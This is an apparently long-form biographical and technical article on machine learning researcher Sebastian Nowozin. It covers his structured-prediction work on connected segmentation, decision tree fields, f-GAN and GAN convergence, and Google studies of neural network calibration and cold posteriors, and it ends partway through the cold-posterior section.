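# Sebastian Nowozin: career and research from Tübingen to Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind

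## Doctoral work in Tübingen and the posts that followed

Sebastian Nowozin is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind in London, where he applies AI to the natural sciences. His earlier research covered computer vision, generative models (models that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data), and the reliability of neural networks' confidence estimates. He did his doctorate in Tübingen, Germany, and has since alternated between Microsoft and Google.

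Before Tübingen, Nowozin earned a Master of Engineering at Shanghai Jiaotong University and a diploma in computer science, with distinction, at the Technical University of Berlin in 2006. Microsoft's speaker biography for his talk *Structured Prediction Models for High-level Computer Vision Tasks* lists both degrees. In the Tübingen AI Center's profile *Meet our Alumnus*, he recalls joining Bernhard Schölkopf's Empirical Inference department at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen in the summer of 2006 and graduating in autumn 2009. The profile gives his current title as Distinguished Scientist.

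From Tübingen he went to Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. Neither the alumni profile nor his homepage, *Dr. Sebastian Nowozin*, gives exact dates for this first Microsoft period. It began after his graduation, and he was there by the time *Structured Learning and Prediction in Computer Vision* (Nowozin and Lampert, 2011) gave Microsoft as his address. He started as a researcher in the Machine Learning and Perception group. A later speaker biography from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes him as Principal Researcher in the Machine Intelligence and Perception group, which he went on to lead. His papers from these years include f-GAN (2016), on training a generator against a second network.

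He then joined the Google Brain team in Berlin, where he co-wrote a 2019 paper benchmarking how well neural networks estimate their own uncertainty. In June 2020 he returned to Microsoft Research Cambridge and led its Machine Intelligence research theme until July 2022. Microsoft's page for his talk also lists him as Partner Research Manager, without dates. He has been with Google DeepMind since 2022 and, with 17 co-authors, wrote the 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery.

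### A Berlin degree for research in Tübingen

Max Planck institutes do not award doctorates, so their students take the degree from a university. Nowozin received his doctorate summa cum laude from TU Berlin, for a thesis he completed there and at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. Matthew Blaschko also received a TU Berlin doctorate for work at the institute, according to a biography from the British Machine Vision Association, and the Max Planck entry for Jan Eichhorn's *Applications of Kernel Machines to Structured Data* (2007) lists the same two institutions.

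Sources differ on the name of the institute. A Max Planck catalogue entry for a paper by Nowozin and Bakir lists the Empirical Inference department under Biological Cybernetics, which is also the address on Nowozin's papers from the time. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* for him and the alumni profile list the department under the Institute for Intelligent Systems. The department moved there after he had left, and the newer pages use its current institute.

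The Max Planck entry for the thesis, *Learning with Structured Data* (2009), lists TU Berlin as the degree-granting institution but no supervisor. Schölkopf headed the department. Nowozin mentions an unnamed supervisor when he tells the Tübingen AI Center about his arrival. People at the institute openly discussed new and sometimes fragile ideas, and he liked to join in, mostly by looking for flaws. In his second month, after he had criticised somebody's idea, his supervisor took him aside and said something like, "Here we usually try to support each other, not shut each others' ideas down". He says the remark hit a nerve and changed how he saw himself and dealt with other researchers.

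He also recalls that machine learning had few successful applications in computer vision in 2009, although he thinks the main ideas behind the next decade's progress already existed.

### Predicting many labels at once

Much of computer vision at the time involved problems like image segmentation, such as marking which parts of a photograph show an aeroplane and which show the background. This is a case of structured prediction, which means predicting many linked outputs at once, such as a label for every pixel, instead of a single number or class. In a tutorial, Lampert (2013) describes structured data as data in which both the parts and how they belong together carry information. For example, a grey patch in a photograph might be fuselage or runway, and the neighbouring patches help determine which.

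If a program cuts the picture into 100 patches and labels each one as object or background, there are 2^100 possible labellings, or roughly 10^30. No computer can check them all, so the model must have a form that lets an algorithm find a good labelling without checking most of the others.

A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to possible outcomes instead of giving one answer. The kind that Nowozin used in Tübingen, a random field, does this through an energy, which is a total penalty for each labelling. Some terms of the energy measure how badly a patch's appearance fits its label. Others apply to pairs of neighbouring patches and typically penalise a pair with different labels. If x is the image, y a labelling and w the model's weights, then

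p(y | x, w) = exp(−E(y; x, w)) / Z

where E is the energy and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all the labellings add up to one. A labelling whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. To segment the image is to find the labelling with the lowest energy.

The weights w are learned from training images. In his doctoral work on segmentation, Nowozin searched for a single best set of weights. Another approach is to keep a whole probability distribution over the weights, given the training data, which Bayesian statisticians call the posterior. With little data, many different settings of the weights explain the training images about equally well, so the posterior spreads over all of them, and predictions that average over it reflect that uncertainty. Nowozin took up this second approach for neural networks years later, and he discusses its connections to his thesis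 on The Thesis Review, a podcast by Sean Welleck.

The thesis itself has two halves, according to the abstract of *Learning with Structured Data*. In the first half the structure is in the input. An image or a video is a collection of related parts and does not come as a tidy list of numbers, so Nowozin developed a general framework based on substructures and applied it to recognising classes of objects and human actions. Most of his papers with Gökhan Bakır and Koji Tsuda belong to this line of work, to judge by the titles in dblp's *Sebastian Nowozin*, a bibliography of computer science:

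- *Weighted Substructure Mining for Image Analysis* (2007), with both of them, Takeaki Uno and Taku Kudo, applied the mining of substructures to images.
- *Discriminative Subsequence Mining for Action Classification* (2007), again with both, used subsequences to tell human actions apart.
- *Frequent Subgraph Retrieval in Geometric Graph Databases* (2008), with Tsuda alone, dealt with finding recurring parts of graphs, which are networks of points and links.
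- *gBoost* (2009), with Tsuda, Hiroto Saigo and others, covered classification and regression on graphs.
- *A decoupled approach to exemplar-based unsupervised learning* (2008), with Bakır alone, is the odd one out and concerned learning without labels.

The second half of the thesis covers structure in the output, specifically segmentations that must satisfy some global property. The main example is connectedness.

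### Keeping an object in one piece

The energy of a random field usually contains terms only for single patches and pairs of patches, so it can express that neighbours tend to agree but nothing about the shape of the whole. A model may therefore mark a wing, a tail and a piece of runway as three separate bits of aeroplane. In *Global Connectivity Potentials for Random Field Models*, Nowozin and Lampert (2009) set out to require that everything labelled as the object form a single connected region. This is often reasonable, since 70% of the training and validation images in PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard set of photographs for testing vision systems, contain no more than one object of any given class.

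The requirement has to become something an optimiser can handle. Let y_i be 1 if patch i belongs to the object and 0 if it does not. Take two patches i and j that do not touch, and take any set S of other patches that separates them, meaning that every path from i to j passes through S. Then

y_i + y_j − (sum of y_k over all k in S) ≤ 1

If i and j are both in the object, the left side starts at 2, so at least one patch in S must also be in the object to bring it down to 1. Suppose there are two routes from i to j, one through a and then b, the other through c. The smallest separating sets are {a, c} and {b, c}. Choosing c satisfies both inequalities. Choosing only a satisfies the one for {a, c} but breaks the one for {b, c}, as it should, because the route through a also needs b. Nowozin and Lampert proved that these inequalities, taken over all pairs and all separating sets, describe the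 connected labellings exactly.

Two obstacles remain. Finding the best connected labelling is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case, and the number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of patches. To make the search easier, Nowozin and Lampert relaxed the problem by letting each y_i take any value between 0 and 1, which turns it into a linear program that good standard solvers can handle. They also added inequalities only when needed. Their algorithm first solves the problem without any connectivity inequalities, then repeatedly adds the one that the solution violates most and solves again, until it finds no violation.

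Nowozin and Lampert search for a violated inequality by solving a maximum-flow problem, which avoids going through exponentially many sets. The flow is like water running from i to j through the other patches, where each patch k lets through at most y_k and the links between patches have no limit. The largest flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of patches that would block it, and that set is the separating set to check. In the small example, if i and j are 1, a is 0.3, b is 0.6 and c is 0.2, the route through a and b carries 0.3 and the route through c carries 0.2. The flow is therefore 0.5 and the separating set is {a, c}. The left side of the inequality is then 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the algorithm adds that inequality. Maximum flow can be computed efficiently, so each round of the search takes polynomial time.

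They first tried the constraint on an artificial task, recovering an X-shaped pattern on a 32-by-32-pixel grid from noisy evidence. They varied the noise and the strength of the pull between neighbours and ran every setting 30 times. The constrained model had a lower error than the plain random field model in almost all settings. It also beat the shortcut of running the plain model and keeping the largest connected piece, except where the pull between neighbours was very weak. In one typical run, the plain model had an error of 36, the shortcut 46 and the constrained model 28.

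For a harder test on photographs, Nowozin and Lampert used the 1,023 images of PASCAL VOC 2008 with known segmentations. They cut each image into about 100 patches and treated each of the 20 classes as a separate object-or-background problem. They compared a plain random field with a hard version, which forbids disconnected objects, and a soft version, which penalises them with a weight learned from the data. The score is the number of pixels labelled as the object in both the model's output and the correct segmentation, divided by the number labelled as the object in either, so 1 is perfect. The last row is the unweighted average of their 20 class scores.

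| Class | Plain | Hard constraint | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.355 | 0.380 | 0.341 |
| Cat | 0.278 | 0.311 | 0.283 |
| Bus | 0.383 | 0.391 | 0.406 |
| Cow | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.270 |
| Bottle | 0.138 | 0.115 | 0.130 |
| Sheep | 0.298 | 0.249 | 0.277 |
| Average of 20 classes | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.227 |

At least one of the connected models beats the plain one in 11 of the 20 classes. The pattern makes sense because photographs of aeroplanes and cats usually show one large object, whereas bottles and sheep tend to come in groups, for which the constraint is false. But the gains and losses cancel, so the average does not change. Nowozin and Lampert wrote in their abstract that the connectedness prior significantly reduces the error on both tasks, which is too strong for the photographs. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the constraint helps with objects that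 usually appear alone. Even then, it cannot correct a segmentation that was wrong to begin with, as they showed with one of their aeroplanes.

The soft version does worse than the plain model on aeroplanes, even though it can reproduce that model by setting its penalty to zero. This is probably a problem with the learning, since some classes had as few as 44 training images.

Lampert returned to the problem two years later with other co-authors. In *Enforcing topological constraints in random field image segmentation*, Chen, Freedman and Lampert (2011) called the 2009 method the only successful one for keeping a whole object connected without help from a user. But they said it could not handle more than a few hundred patches in reasonable time, which is enough for a coarsely divided photograph but far too few for individual pixels. They also noted that the relaxation is not tight, so the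 solver sometimes returns fractions where the answer should be yes or no. The 2009 abstract uses "provably tight" in a different sense. Nowozin and Lampert had proved that each inequality from a smallest separating set is as strong as a single inequality can be, but not that all of them together rule out every fractional answer, and one of their own X patterns had come out fractional. Chen and colleagues instead adjusted the evidence for individual pixels until an ordinary solver produced a connected object, which was much faster and could also rule out holes.

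The sheep and bottles are a small example of misspecification, where the truth lies outside anything the model can express. Nowozin argued in his Microsoft talk that most computer vision models are misspecified, and that researchers should choose their estimation methods with that in mind. His homepage still lists the consequences of misspecification among his research interests.

He kept working on structured prediction with Lampert after moving to Cambridge. They published a longer journal version of the connectivity work in 2010 and then the 2011 monograph, which introduces the main structured models in vision in about 180 pages. Nowozin, Gehler and colleagues (2014), including Lampert, edited *Advanced Structured Prediction* for MIT Press. Nowozin's interest in optimisation, on which the connectivity method depends heavily, led him to edit a second book, *Optimization for Machine Learning*,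 with Suvrit Sra and Stephen J. Wright (49th Shelf, *About Sebastian Nowozin*). He also organised a workshop series of the same name at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, from 2008 to 2011, and reviewed for the leading conferences and journals in machine learning and computer vision.

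## Microsoft Research Cambridge: computer vision and generative models

In a standard random field, the designer decides in advance whether and how the penalty for giving two neighbouring pixels different labels depends on the image. At Microsoft, Nowozin, Rother and colleagues had the model learn this dependence instead in *Decision Tree Fields* (2011). The model uses decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, to select the energies for each part of the image.

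### Decision tree fields

Each kind of pair, say a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, has its own tree. The tests are about the image, for example whether one of the two pixels is brighter than some threshold. The program starts at the root and follows the answers down to a leaf. Every node on the way holds a table with one energy for each combination of the two labels, and the program adds up the tables it passes. In the notation of Nowozin, Rother and colleagues (2015), in *Decision Tree Fields to Map Dataset Content to a Set of Parameters*, Microsoft's patent on the method, this is roughly

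E(y_i, y_j; x, w) = sum of w(n, y_i, y_j) over the nodes n on the path

where the image x determines the path. Suppose the root charges 1 for two different labels, and a leaf for pairs with a sharp change of colour adds −0.8. A change of label then costs only 0.2 where the colour also changes, which is where the edge of an object is likely to be. Trees for single pixels work in the same way.

Training such a model directly would require computing the constant Z, a sum over all possible labellings. Nowozin and his co-authors instead maximised the pseudolikelihood, which uses the probability of each pixel's correct label given the correct labels of all the other pixels. Each sum then covers only the possible labels of one pixel. Once the trees are in place, the problem is also convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. They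 could therefore learn more than a million weights.

One of their test problems, "Snakes", shows what the trees add. Each snake is a line of 10 pixels, and the colour of a pixel gives the direction of the next one: red for north, green for south, yellow for east and blue for west. The task is to number the pixels from head to tail. A pixel's colour alone gives almost no information about its number, but if the pixel is red, the one above it has the next number. A decision tree can test for red and select a table that favours this combination. A standard random field uses one table for all vertical pairs, whichever way the snake is going. In a comparison that *Regression Tree Fields*, by Jancsary, Nowozin and colleagues, later reprinted, the decision tree field labelled 99.40% of pixels correctly and the standard field 91.90%.

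The advantage was much smaller on other problems. For filling in small hidden parts of handwritten Chinese characters, the same comparison gives 76.01% against 75.18%. In Nowozin, Rother and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material*, there are two further tests:

- The model had to assign the pixels of a depth image to 31 body parts after training on only 30 images. It got 27.35% right and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, got 23.39%, even though the researchers had tuned some of the forest's weights on the test data.
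- On outdoor scenes with labels such as sky, tree and road, it did no better than a standard random field at 67.5%, and the best published method had reached 79.42%. The researchers suspected that the labels had too little structure, or that 572 training images were too few to reveal it.

The method helps when the relation between two labels depends strongly on what the image shows, as it does by design in the artificial "Snakes" case.

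The other drawback was speed. Finding the best labelling is hard when energies can push neighbouring labels apart as well as together, and one Chinese character took about 20 seconds. Jeremy Jancsary of the Vienna University of Technology published a successor, the regression tree field, with Nowozin, Toby Sharp and Carsten Rother in 2012. Its trees select quadratic energies, so the best labelling is the solution of a system of linear equations. The new model cut the time per character to less than half a second and raised the accuracy to 77.55%, although on "Snakes" it stayed slightly behind at 98.77%.

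### Depth cameras

Nowozin also worked on time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance by sending out light and recording its return. *Bayesian Time-of-Flight for Realtime Shape, Illumination and Albedo* (Adam, Dann and colleagues, 2015), a collaboration with a Microsoft imaging team in Haifa, presents a probabilistic model of how a pixel's readings arise from three unknowns: the distance, the reflectivity of the surface and the background light. Bayes' rule turns the readings into a posterior over distance, so the camera can report how uncertain each measurement is. This calculation is too slow to run for every pixel 30 times a second, so the researchers ran it in advance on many simulated scenes and trained regression trees to reproduce the answers. The camera only has to run the trees. The researchers could therefore improve the model, for instance to account for light that reaches the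 camera by two paths, without changing the camera's program. *Dynamic Time-Of-Flight* (Schober, Adam and colleagues, 2017) later added information from earlier frames, which the camera had previously discarded.

### f-GAN

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. A GAN has two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an output such as an image. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Making an image takes one pass through the generator, but there is no practical way to compute how probable a given image is under the model. GANs therefore can't be fitted the way probabilistic models usually are, by choosing the weights that make the training data most probable.

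Goodfellow and colleagues had shown that GAN training approximately minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, one of many measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) showed that the same kind of training works for a family of these measures, the f-divergences. Botond Cseke and Ryota Tomioka were colleagues in Nowozin's group at Cambridge, and Tomioka later worked with him on Timewarp, a method for simulating molecules.

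Let P be the distribution of the real data and Q that of the generator's output, with probabilities p(x) and q(x). An f-divergence is

D_f(P||Q) = sum over x of q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. The function f must be convex (curved upwards or straight) and f(1) must be 0. If P and Q are the same, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)). Choosing f(u) = −ln u gives the reverse KL divergence, in which P and Q swap places.

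The formula is no use for training as it stands, because nobody knows p(x) for real images and q(x) is out of reach too. All that is available is samples from both. The way around this uses the conjugate of f, written f*:

f*(t) = the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u

It follows that f*(t) is at least ut − f(u) whatever u is, and therefore

f(u) ≥ ut − f*(t)

Now put p(x)/q(x) in place of u and any function T(x) in place of t, as long as f* is finite there, and multiply both sides by q(x):

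q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) ≥ p(x) T(x) − q(x) f*(T(x))

Adding this up over all x gives

D_f(P||Q) ≥ E_P[T(x)] − E_Q[f*(T(x))]

where E_P is the average over real data and E_Q the average over the generator's output. Samples are enough to estimate both averages. The two sides are equal when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)), where f′ is the slope of f. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan had published this bound in 2010 as a way of estimating a divergence between two fixed distributions. Nowozin and colleagues used it to train a generator. T is the discriminator, and its training pushes the right-hand side up, towards the true divergence. The generator's training pushes the same quantity down by changing Q.

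Suppose there are two possible outcomes, with probabilities P = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (0.5, 0.5). For the KL divergence, the conjugate is f*(t) = exp(t − 1), and the best discriminator is T = 1 + ln(p/q). The ratios p/q are 1.6 and 0.4, so T is about 1.470 for the first outcome and 0.084 for the second.

- The average of T under P is 0.8 × 1.470 + 0.2 × 0.084, or about 1.193.
- f*(T) is simply p/q again, and its average under Q is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.
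- The bound is therefore about 0.193, which is also what the KL formula gives directly: 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4.

A discriminator partway through training might have T = (1.3, 0.5) instead, which gives a bound of about 0.162, an underestimate. At the best T, the generator can lower the bound by raising the average of f*(T), which is 1.6 for the first outcome and 0.4 for the second. It should therefore produce the first outcome more often, which is correct because P gives that outcome 0.8 and Q only 0.5. But if T never changed, the generator would continue until it produced only the first outcome. The discriminator therefore has to be updated as the generator changes, and this causes much of the difficulty of training GANs.

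The original GAN is one member of the family. If D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is real, setting T = ln D and f*(t) = −ln(1 − exp(t)) gives Goodfellow's objective exactly. To switch to another divergence, a programmer needs to change only the loss and the discriminator's last step, which keeps T within the range where f* is finite.

### Does the choice of divergence matter?

Nowozin and colleagues first tested adversarial training on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The data came from a mixture of several bell curves, but the generator could produce only one, so no setting of its two parameters could fully match the data. They compared the fit from adversarial training with the best possible fit.

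| Divergence | Best mean | Mean found by training | Best standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
| Reverse KL | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Jeffrey | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Pearson | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1.93 |

Training came close to the best fit for each divergence, but the best fits differ widely. KL heavily penalises a model that assigns little probability where data occur, so the fitted curve is wide. Reverse KL penalises a model for putting probability where there are few data, so the fitted curve is narrower and centred elsewhere. Each trained model also scored best on the divergence used to train it. As in Nowozin's work on segmentation, the model is misspecified, and here the choice of divergence determines which wrong model training produces.

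The experiments with images gave less clear results. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the generator trained with KL had a log-likelihood score of 416, compared with 305 for the one trained with the original GAN objective (higher is better). The researchers had to estimate these scores from about 16,000 samples per model, which is far too few for images with 784 pixels, and repeated runs differed by up to 50. They called the results "not entirely conclusive". They then trained generators with three divergences on 168,103 photographs of classrooms, and all three produced equally realistic pictures.

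The f-GAN paper notes that the divergences lead to different results only when the generator is not rich enough to match the data. That can hardly explain why the classroom pictures looked similar across divergences, since a 2016 generator was unlikely to match the full distribution of such photographs. A more likely reason is that 16 samples from each model show whether the pictures are realistic but not which kinds of classroom are missing. The experiments do not give a practical reason to prefer one divergence for photographs. The paper's stronger contribution is its theory, which explains what a discriminator computes and lets researchers use discriminators for other purposes.

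Nowozin made that case in *Probabilistic Deep Learning*, a 2017 talk in Tübingen, where he described GANs as possible building blocks for larger models. He also presented work with Tomioka and Diane Bouchacourt of Oxford on a different generative model, the variational autoencoder, which encodes an input as a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. They trained it on groups of examples that share one property, so that a separate part of the list would represent that property.

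### Why GAN training can go in circles

Ordinary training lowers one quantity until it stops falling, but in a GAN each network's update changes the problem the other has to solve, and the two may never settle. Nowozin and colleagues had proved that their training method converges near a solution, but only if the objective there is strongly convex in the generator's weights (shaped like a bowl) and strongly concave in the discriminator's (like an upturned bowl). He then studied what happens without these conditions with Lars Mescheder, a doctoral student in Tübingen supported by Microsoft's PhD scholarship programme, and Andreas Geiger, of Tübingen and ETH Zürich. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) first examined the numerical behaviour of the training. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) then gave an example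 that can be worked out by hand.

They called it the Dirac-GAN. All the real data are the single number 0. The generator always outputs one number, θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx, where a high value marks x as generated. Each network thus has one parameter, and the solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0. In the simplest version of the loss, with both networks updated at once and a learning rate h, a training step is

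θ ← θ − hψ

ψ ← ψ + hθ

The generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator starts flat, at ψ = 0. The discriminator tilts upwards on the generator's side, which pushes θ down towards 0. The tilt is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. The discriminator then tilts the other way, and the cycle repeats.

With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the parameters move in a circle around the solution. With a finite learning rate h, each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + h², so the parameters drift away. At h = 0.1, they are 64% further from the solution after 100 steps than at the start. A smaller learning rate slows the drift but does not stop it. Updating the two networks in turn gave stable cycles, which do not reach the solution either. The conditions of the f-GAN proof fail here because the objective does not depend on θ when ψ = 0.

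Nothing in the training rewards the discriminator for becoming flat, even when the generator is already perfect. Mescheder and colleagues therefore added a penalty on its slope at the real data, known as R1:

R1 = (γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over the real data

Here ∇D(x) measures how steeply the discriminator's output changes around x, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so the discriminator's step becomes ψ ← ψ + h(θ − γψ). The extra term shrinks ψ at each step and turns the circle into an inward spiral. With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, 100 steps from the same starting point reduce the distance to the equilibrium to less than a hundredth of its original value. The penalty simplifies one that Nowozin had developed in 2017 with Kevin Roth, Aurelien Lucchi and Thomas Hofmann.

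Realistic images occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel values, just as the number 0 occupies a very thin part of the number line. A discriminator can be steep in the directions that lead away from the real images, and comparing real images with perfect imitations does not correct this. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training converges near a solution if the data are spread out smoothly. The Dirac-GAN shows that training can fail when they are not. The Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant meant to make training more stable, also fails on this example if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates for each generator update. Adding random noise to the data makes training converge.

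Mescheder and colleagues then proved that the R1 penalty makes GANs in general converge, under assumptions that limit how far the result applies in practice. The proof assumes that training starts close enough to a solution, that the learning rate is small enough, and that the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly. Under the last assumption, the choice of divergence makes no difference to the final model. The proof does not cover misspecified models, for which f-GAN had shown that the choice does matter. They also left the effect of training on a limited number of samples for later work.

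Their experiments suggest that the penalty is useful beyond these conditions. On two-dimensional problems, where they could measure how close the generator got to the data, it did slightly better than no penalty and than the Wasserstein variant with its own gradient penalty. They then trained generators on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Training was stable with R1, whereas generators trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image. But the Wasserstein variant had worked well for other researchers despite failing on the Dirac-GAN, and Mescheder and colleagues did not explain why. Failure on the Dirac-GAN therefore does not reliably predict failure on images.

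Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin worked together again, with two others, on *Occupancy Networks* (2019), a method for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes. By then GANs were a leading way to generate images. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have since largely displaced them. In 2016, Nowozin and colleagues had listed an early form of diffusion among the alternatives to GANs.

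## Google Brain in Berlin: testing whether neural networks know when they are wrong

A neural network that classifies images usually gives a probability for every class, and the highest serves as its confidence. At Google Brain, Nowozin worked on two studies of how reliable these probabilities are and whether Bayesian methods improve them.

### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 are right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error summarizes such gaps over a whole test set. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If the same network also makes 300 predictions at 60% confidence and 180 are right, that bin has no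 gap, and the error over all 400 predictions is 5 points.

A well-calibrated network can still be useless. With ten equally common classes, a network that ignores the image and gives every class 10% has no calibration error at all. Two other measures also reward a network for telling the classes apart:

- The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
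- The negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class.

Lower Brier scores and negative log-likelihoods are better. With only two classes, the 100 predictions at 90% confidence have an average Brier score of 0.50 and an average negative log-likelihood of 0.76. At 70% confidence, which matches the accuracy, the scores would be 0.42 and 0.61, the lowest possible at any single confidence level.

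### The 2019 benchmark

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary test data may not remain so under dataset shift, when the data it is used on differs from its training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared the main methods for estimating uncertainty under increasingly strong shifts. Nowozin was the sixth of nine authors. Yaniv Ovadia and Emily Fertig were joint first authors, and Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind and Jasper Snoek of Google were the corresponding authors.

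The tests covered several kinds of data:

- handwritten digits from MNIST, which the researchers rotated or moved sideways;
- photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and from ImageNet, with 16 kinds of distortion such as blur, each at five strengths;
- newsgroup posts, with ten topics for training and ten others as the shifted data;
- 37 million records of online advertisements from the company Criteo, in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries at random.

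They also gave the networks inputs that belonged to none of the classes, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

The researchers compared four methods with a baseline, an ordinary network. Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence after training. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, in this case ten, trained from different random starting points. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages its predictions over many passes. Stochastic variational inference approximates the posterior over the network's weights with a simpler distribution. The researchers also tried versions of dropout and stochastic variational inference that treat only the final layer as uncertain, but these did little better than the baseline.

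The table shows the expected calibration error on distorted photographs, in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
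| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew, but ensembles held up best under the stronger distortions. They also had the best median Brier score on both sets of photographs. Dropout was less consistent. On ImageNet it improved calibration, but its median Brier score of 0.754 was worse than the ordinary network's 0.733.

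Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Researchers choose that number using held-out data from the same source as the training data. Suppose a network's scores for two classes differ by 4, which corresponds to 98% confidence. Dividing by 2 reduces this to 88%, which may match the network's accuracy on clear images. If blur then lowers the accuracy to 60% but the scores still differ by 4, the confidence stays at 88%, because the divisor does not depend on the image. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no adjustment, with a median error of 11.3 points compared with 9.7.

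An ensemble's confidence can change with the input because its members tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on strange ones, and averaging turns disagreement into lower confidence. If three networks each give 90% to a different one of three classes and 5% to each of the others, the average is 33% for every class. Ovadia and colleagues tested single networks with twice as many filters to check that size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. These larger networks did no better under medium or strong shift. Five members gave most of the benefit, though that still means training, storing and running five networks.

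There were exceptions. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal digits but was the most reliable under strong shift. The researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet. On the advertising data, ensembles had the best median Brier score but were no better calibrated than the ordinary network. In another test, on bacterial DNA that included unknown species, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

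Later work found that averaging over models does not always protect against shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 test in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using samples that followed the true posterior far more closely than those of earlier methods. This Bayesian average was the least robust of the methods they compared. Ensembles remained more robust, and under strong distortion even a single ordinary network did better than the Bayesian average.

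The 2019 ranking may not hold for current large models. The benchmark's largest image network had 50 layers, and its text network was tiny by today's standards. Large language models learn from such broad data that it is often unclear what counts as a shift, and they write text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Training ten of them and averaging their answers is also rarely affordable, so whether ensembles would still perform best is an open question. The warning about calibration still applies to models of any size, because adjusting a model's confidence on one kind of data does not guarantee that its confidence will be reliable on another.

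### Cold posteriors

The Bayesian methods in the benchmark used rough approximations of the posterior, and many researchers expected better approximations to give better predictions. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) tested this. Nowozin was the last of ten authors, a position often given to a senior researcher. The paper lists him at Microsoft but notes that he did the work at Google. Florian Wenzel, Kevin Roth and Bastiaan Veeling contributed equally as first authors. Roth had already worked with Nowozin on the 2017 GAN penalty. Snoek, Tim Salimans and Rodolphe Jenatton were among the co-authors at Google.

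The posterior has the same form as the random fields of Nowozin's thesis, except that the energy now belongs to a setting θ of the network's weights:

p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T)

U(θ) = −(sum of log p(y_i | x_i, θ) over the training examples) − log p(θ)

Here D is the training data and p(θ) is the prior, the distribution over weights before seeing any data. The energy U is low for weights that fit the data well and have high probability under the prior. T is a temperature, and T = 1 gives the Bayes posterior. At T = 0.1, an energy difference of 1 changes the probability by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 2.7. Lowering T to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. A posterior with T below 1 is called cold.

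Bayesian theory offers no reason to do this. If the model and the prior are correct, no temperature can give better predictions on average than T = 1.

Wenzel and colleagues used a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They sampled weights by adding noise to the steps of ordinary training, then averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks for the images and 7 for the reviews. On CIFAR-10, the Bayes posterior was 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single network with ordinary training. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better results, and even T = 0.0001 beat the single network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature also improved calibration and the Brier score on both datasets.

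Bad sampling could have produced the same pattern, so they checked for it in several ways:

- In an accurate simulation, certain quantities have a known distribution. Two of 132 measurements on the image network fell outside the range that should contain 99% of them, which is about what chance would produce.
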